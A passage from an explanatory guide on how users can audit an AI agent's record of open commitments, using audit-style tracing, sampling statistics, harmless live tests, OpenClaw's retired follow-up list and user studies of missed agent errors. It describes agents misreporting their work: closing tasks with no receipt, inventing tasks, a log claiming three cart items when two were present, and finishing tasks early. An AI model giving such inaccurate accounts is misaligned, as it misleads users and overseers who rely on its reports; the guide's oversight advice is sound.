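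Someone also has to maintain the rules. Khalastchi notes that tracking each task's life cycle takes storage and the work of writing policies. Anthropic notes that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which become outdated as models improve. Its engineers added context resets because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks early when it neared its context limit. A rule that makes an agent confirm every entry may likewise become a nuisance with a more reliable model.

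A complete history can also conflict with privacy. Ding and colleagues point out that a log nobody can alter makes it hard to honour a request to delete personal information. An operator could keep the order number and quantity for the accounts and delete the surrounding conversation, but would then lose the evidence of who asked for what.

Some requests don't fit the fields. "Keep an eye on the furniture budget" has no clear end, and "make the meeting rooms nicer" has no obvious condition of satisfaction. If the agent invents one, such as "order 30 chairs", later sessions may treat its guess as the user's instruction. The agent should instead save the user's exact words, leave the unknown fields blank and ask about them when they affect what it does next. Purchases, promises to other people and anything that waits for a later session need an entry, but small tasks that finish within one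 session rarely do.

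## How can a user check which tasks an agent thinks are open?

The simplest check is to ask the agent what it still has to do. A wrong answer reveals an error at once, but an answer that looks right is weaker evidence. The agent answers from the same context and stored notes it works from, so if a compaction summary left out a promise, the answer will probably leave it out too. An agent can also list a task correctly and then fail to do it when it is due.

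Asking about a task can also change the result, because the question puts the task back into the agent's context. The user then can't tell from the answer whether the agent would have remembered the task unprompted. With some models, mentioning a finished task is enough to make the agent repeat it.

Financial auditors face a similar problem, because the managers they question also prepared the accounts. *The Auditor’s Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, a statement from the US securities regulator (SEC), lists "only performing inquiries" among audit shortcomings. The Center for Audit Quality (2019), a US body for auditors of public companies, warns that asking management is not enough to establish whether a company's internal reviews work. It adds that a sign-off by itself is little or no evidence, a warning that also applies to an agent's "all done".

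### Four checks on the record

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the US standard on audit evidence, directs auditors to test the accuracy and completeness of the company-produced information they use, or the company's controls over them. Auditors do much of this by comparing the accounts with source documents in both directions. A user can compare a commitment record with messages in the same way, then make two checks on the statuses.

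1. Trace from messages to the record. Pick messages in which the user asked for something or the agent promised something, and look for the matching entries. A commitment with no entry is missing from the record.
2. Vouch from the record back to messages. Pick entries and find the message behind each one. If there is none, the agent has invented the task or turned a passing remark into one. If there is one, compare the quantity, date and condition.
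3. Match every closed entry to a receipt or a valid release. A superseded entry needs the message that replaced it, from someone entitled to change the request.
4. For every open entry, find out what will cause the agent to run when the task falls due. It could be a scheduled job, an incoming email or the user's next message. If nothing will start the agent, it will drop the task even though the entry is correct.

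A user can find commitments missing from the record only by tracing them from the messages. Checking only the record is quicker because it is shorter, but a missing commitment has no entry there to check.

### A worked example

On Thursday evening Alice goes through the week's messages and finds eight commitments. The agent's record has seven entries.

| Message | Entry and status | What Alice finds outside the record |
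|---|---|---|
| Alice: "Please order 40 chairs once the budget is approved" | C-101, superseded | Her later message, "Make it 30" |
| Alice: "Make it 30" | C-102, fulfilled | An order for 30 chairs on the supplier's website |
| Agent to the building manager: "The chairs will come next Friday at 8. I'll tell you if that changes" | C-103, open | A daily job that checks the delivery date |
| Alice: "Remind me on the 1st to call the landlord" | C-104, open | No scheduled job |
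| Agent: "I'll send you the warranty terms tomorrow" | None | No scheduled job |
| Alice: "Book the large meeting room for Monday" | C-105, fulfilled | No booking in the room calendar |
| Alice: "Get a quote for a new printer" | C-106, cancelled | Only a message from Bob: "We don't need a printer" |
| Alice: "Tell me when the invoice arrives" | None | No job watching for it |
| None; Alice wrote only "desks would be nice one day" | C-107, "order five desks", open | Nothing |

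Alice can now work out three shares:

- Commitments recorded: 6 of 8, or 75%.
- Entries with a real commitment behind them: 6 of 7, or 86%.
- Closures supported: 2 of 4, or 50%. The room has no booking, and Bob had no standing to cancel Alice's request for a quote.

The agent owes six things: the delivery notice, the reminder, the warranty terms, the room, the quote and the invoice notice. If Alice had asked it what was open, it could have read out its record accurately and still listed only C-103, C-104 and C-107. Two of those are among the six, and the third is for desks that nobody ordered. Of the six, only the delivery notice has anything set up to make the agent act.

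### How much a clean sample can show

Alice can check one week in full, but after a year the record might contain 400 closed entries. Suppose she picks 30 at random and finds that every one has a receipt or a valid release. If a share p of all the closures is unsupported, the chance that a random sample of n contains none of them is about (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives a clean sample at least 5% of the time comes from

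(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 30 clean entries, Alice can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the closures, or 40 of the 400, are unsupported. A clean sample of 60 lowers the limit to 5%, and one of 300 lowers it to 1%. If one of the 30 is unsupported, the rule no longer applies and the limit rises to about 15%.

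The calculation assumes that Alice picks the entries at random. If she checks the tasks she remembers, she will mostly pick those whose failure she would have noticed anyway. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, but one bad summary can lose several promises at once. She should therefore spread the sample over many sessions, and start a new sample after any change to the model or the harness. Tracing needs a separate sample, drawn from messages.

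### Harmless live tests

Records show how the agent handled past tasks, but some errors may not have had a chance to occur yet. A user can test for these errors by giving the agent a task that does no harm if it goes wrong, such as adding a line to a scratch file.

| Test | Correct result | Likely cause of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a line at 3 pm, cancel it, and later ask how it is going | The agent replies that the user cancelled it, and the file stays empty | A line appears: the agent lost the cancellation or took the question as a new request |
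| Ask for a line on Tuesday, then move it to Wednesday | One line, on Wednesday | Two lines: the old date stayed open. No line: the agent took the change as a cancellation |
| Have a colleague write "don't bother with that line" in a shared channel | The agent keeps the task or asks the user, unless the company's policy lets the colleague cancel it | No line and no question: the agent accepts cancellations from anyone |
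| Ask for a line tomorrow, start a new session and don't mention it again | The line appears on time | No line: the agent stored no entry, or nothing started it |

The user should judge each test by what is in the file rather than by what the agent says it did. Each round should also include an ordinary task that nobody cancels or changes. If the agent doesn't do that task, an empty file after a cancellation isn't evidence that the agent registered the cancellation.

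Passing a test once is little evidence, since the same agent may behave differently the next time. An agent that passes five times in a row could still have a failure rate of 45%. The tests are better at finding faults than at ruling them out, and a user can learn from a single failure which kind of task to stop delegating or to check by hand.

### OpenClaw's list of inferred commitments

Users need to see the record to run these checks. In 2026, OpenClaw, the open-source assistant from the inbox incident, briefly had a feature that came close to providing a visible record. It was introduced as an opt-in setting, according to OpenClaw Hub's *OpenClaw v2026.4.29*, a third-party account of that release.

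After the agent replied to a message, OpenClaw could run a second model pass in a separate context, hidden from the user and the main agent. This pass looked for follow-ups that nobody had explicitly requested. For example, if a user mentioned an interview the next day, the assistant might ask about it afterwards. The pass could also detect the agent's own promises to follow up after something changed. Exact requests such as "Remind me at 3 PM" went to the scheduler instead, so a user would have needed both sources to see all the agent's tasks.

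When the pass found a high-confidence candidate, it stored a due window, a short suggested message, and the agent and channel involved. Once the entry was due, a periodic run called the heartbeat gave it to the agent, which could send one check-in or dismiss the entry. The agent had no tools for this step and did not see the original conversation. A stored follow-up to "I'll order the chairs when the budget is approved" could therefore have led to a message about the chairs, but not to an order.

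In OpenClaw, a user could list the pending entries with the command "openclaw commitments", and use options to include the other entries or filter by agent and status. OpenClaw documented five statuses: pending, sent, dismissed, snoozed and expired. Each line gave an entry's identifier, status, kind of follow-up, earliest due time, channel and suggested message. The follow-up could be a check-in after an event, a deadline check, a check on the user's wellbeing, or an open loop. The user could dismiss an entry by its identifier.

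This list would have supported only part of the audit. A user could look for missing follow-ups by tracing from messages to the list, but the hidden pass kept no record of the candidates it rejected. Vouching was harder because the documented fields did not include the message behind an entry. "Sent" meant that the assistant had sent a check-in, not that anyone had done what was promised. The documentation also used "dismiss" both for the user's command and for the agent's decision to stay silent, so the status alone might not have shown who closed an entry. No status showed that a promise had been fulfilled, released by the creditor or replaced.

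The feature no longer exists. OpenClaw's current guide, *Automation*, reports that version 2026.8.1 stopped extracting follow-ups and removed the command, and that the database update deletes the old entries. A Chinese-language page still presents the command as a way to inspect and clear leftover entries. That page may describe an intermediate stage, because the release notes, *v2026.8.1*, list retiring the feature and retiring its database tables as separate changes. Users who relied on the list lost their pending follow-ups in the update unless they had exported them, although the agent was still obliged to keep its promises.

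An older copy of the guide describes a broader ledger of all background work, with commands to list and audit it. The current guide reports that OpenClaw has removed this ledger too. According to OpenClaw's *Database layout*, most of the old rows remain in the database, but the software no longer uses them.

### What users can see in current assistants

OpenClaw now directs users to explicit automations, which are jobs with a schedule or trigger and written instructions. Users can list the jobs and view past runs. An automation can also wait for a condition, such as budget approval, and record each check. OpenClaw's history shows separately whether the job ran, whether its result reached the user, and whether the whole request was complete. A report that the agent wrote but failed to deliver therefore counts as a failure. However, "complete" describes the job, which can finish without meeting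 the user's condition of satisfaction.

A scheduled job is the best answer to the fourth check, but the user still has to read the conditions under which it runs. OpenClaw disables a recurring job after ten consecutive failed runs. Claude's desktop app runs scheduled tasks only while the app is open and the computer is awake. It skips a run if the computer is asleep at the scheduled time, so a reminder set for 7 am can look correct in the list and never arrive. Anthropic offers cloud tasks for jobs that have to run while the computer is off. Each desktop task has a history where the user can open the session for any run.

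Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) describes an August update that lists everything Claude remembers by topic and lets users edit or delete any item. This makes the memories easier to check, but a memory that Alice wants 30 chairs doesn't show whether the agent still owes them to her.

Tools for professionals offer similar lists. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which helps engineers run cloud systems, has a dashboard of scheduled tasks. Users can edit a task and still see what the agent did before the change.

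These lists all start from a stored job or memory, so users still have to start from the messages to find promises that the agent never stored.

### Do people find the errors?

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when they can see its work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, which passed the supplied checks but broke a requirement. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects.

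| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Went beyond the supplied checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(They fixed the other two defects by less targeted routes.)

Most people did check, but often in ways that couldn't have revealed the problem. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a bill. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, would not necessarily have exposed this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total should then be zero. A similarly specific check for a commitment record would be to ask for the supplier's order for 30 chairs, rather than asking the agent if it is sure the list is right.

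Confidence was a poor guide to success. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

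After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done. The share of defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, though practice may explain some of the increase. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done a task correctly in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this result is tentative. If it holds, it would be better for users to schedule checks of the record than to wait for a mistake to prompt them.

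The layout of an agent's work also matters, though less than a designer might hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, using Magentic-UI, a Microsoft tool in which an agent operates a web browser. In the second, participants judged whether the agent's finished answers were correct. They noticed 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a checklist of requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between layouts, so the gap is only suggestive evidence that layout made the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

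The researchers then built an interface around the checklist. Participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. A neat list of commitments could also make users more confident in an agent when they miss its errors.

Neither research team tested whether users can find a missing or wrongly closed entry in a list that covers weeks of work. A missing entry may be even harder to notice than a silent defect, because nothing on the screen is wrong.

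### Attention, privacy and logs written by the agent

Checking takes time that the agent was supposed to save. Checking 30 entries at two minutes each takes an hour, so it makes sense to check every purchase and every promise to an outsider, but only a sample of the rest.

Tracing in a shared channel can also mean reading other people's messages. Colleagues can avoid reading each other's messages by each tracing their own requests. A second model could do the reading, but it would need access to the same conversations. It should list the commitments it finds before it sees the agent's record, so that the record's omissions don't influence it. Privacy settings can also cause gaps. Claude keeps topics such as health out of its memory unless the user chooses to include them, so a request about a medical appointment might be left off the memory list on purpose.

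The most basic limit is that the agent may have written the evidence. In the first Magentic-UI study, a participant ordering pizza read in the agent's log that it had added three items to the cart and believed it, although the cart in the browser contained two. It is therefore safer for a user to open the cart, the calendar or the supplier's website than to rely on a copy in the agent's notes. Auditors are similarly wary of outside information that reaches them through the company they are auditing, and the PCAOB has separate guidance on judging its reliability.

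A log written by the harness is better than one written by the agent, if the agent can't edit it. But neither the harness nor the supplier has a receipt for a task the agent forgot. The only evidence of that task is the message where someone requested it or the agent promised it, so users should keep these messages somewhere the agent can't delete or change them.
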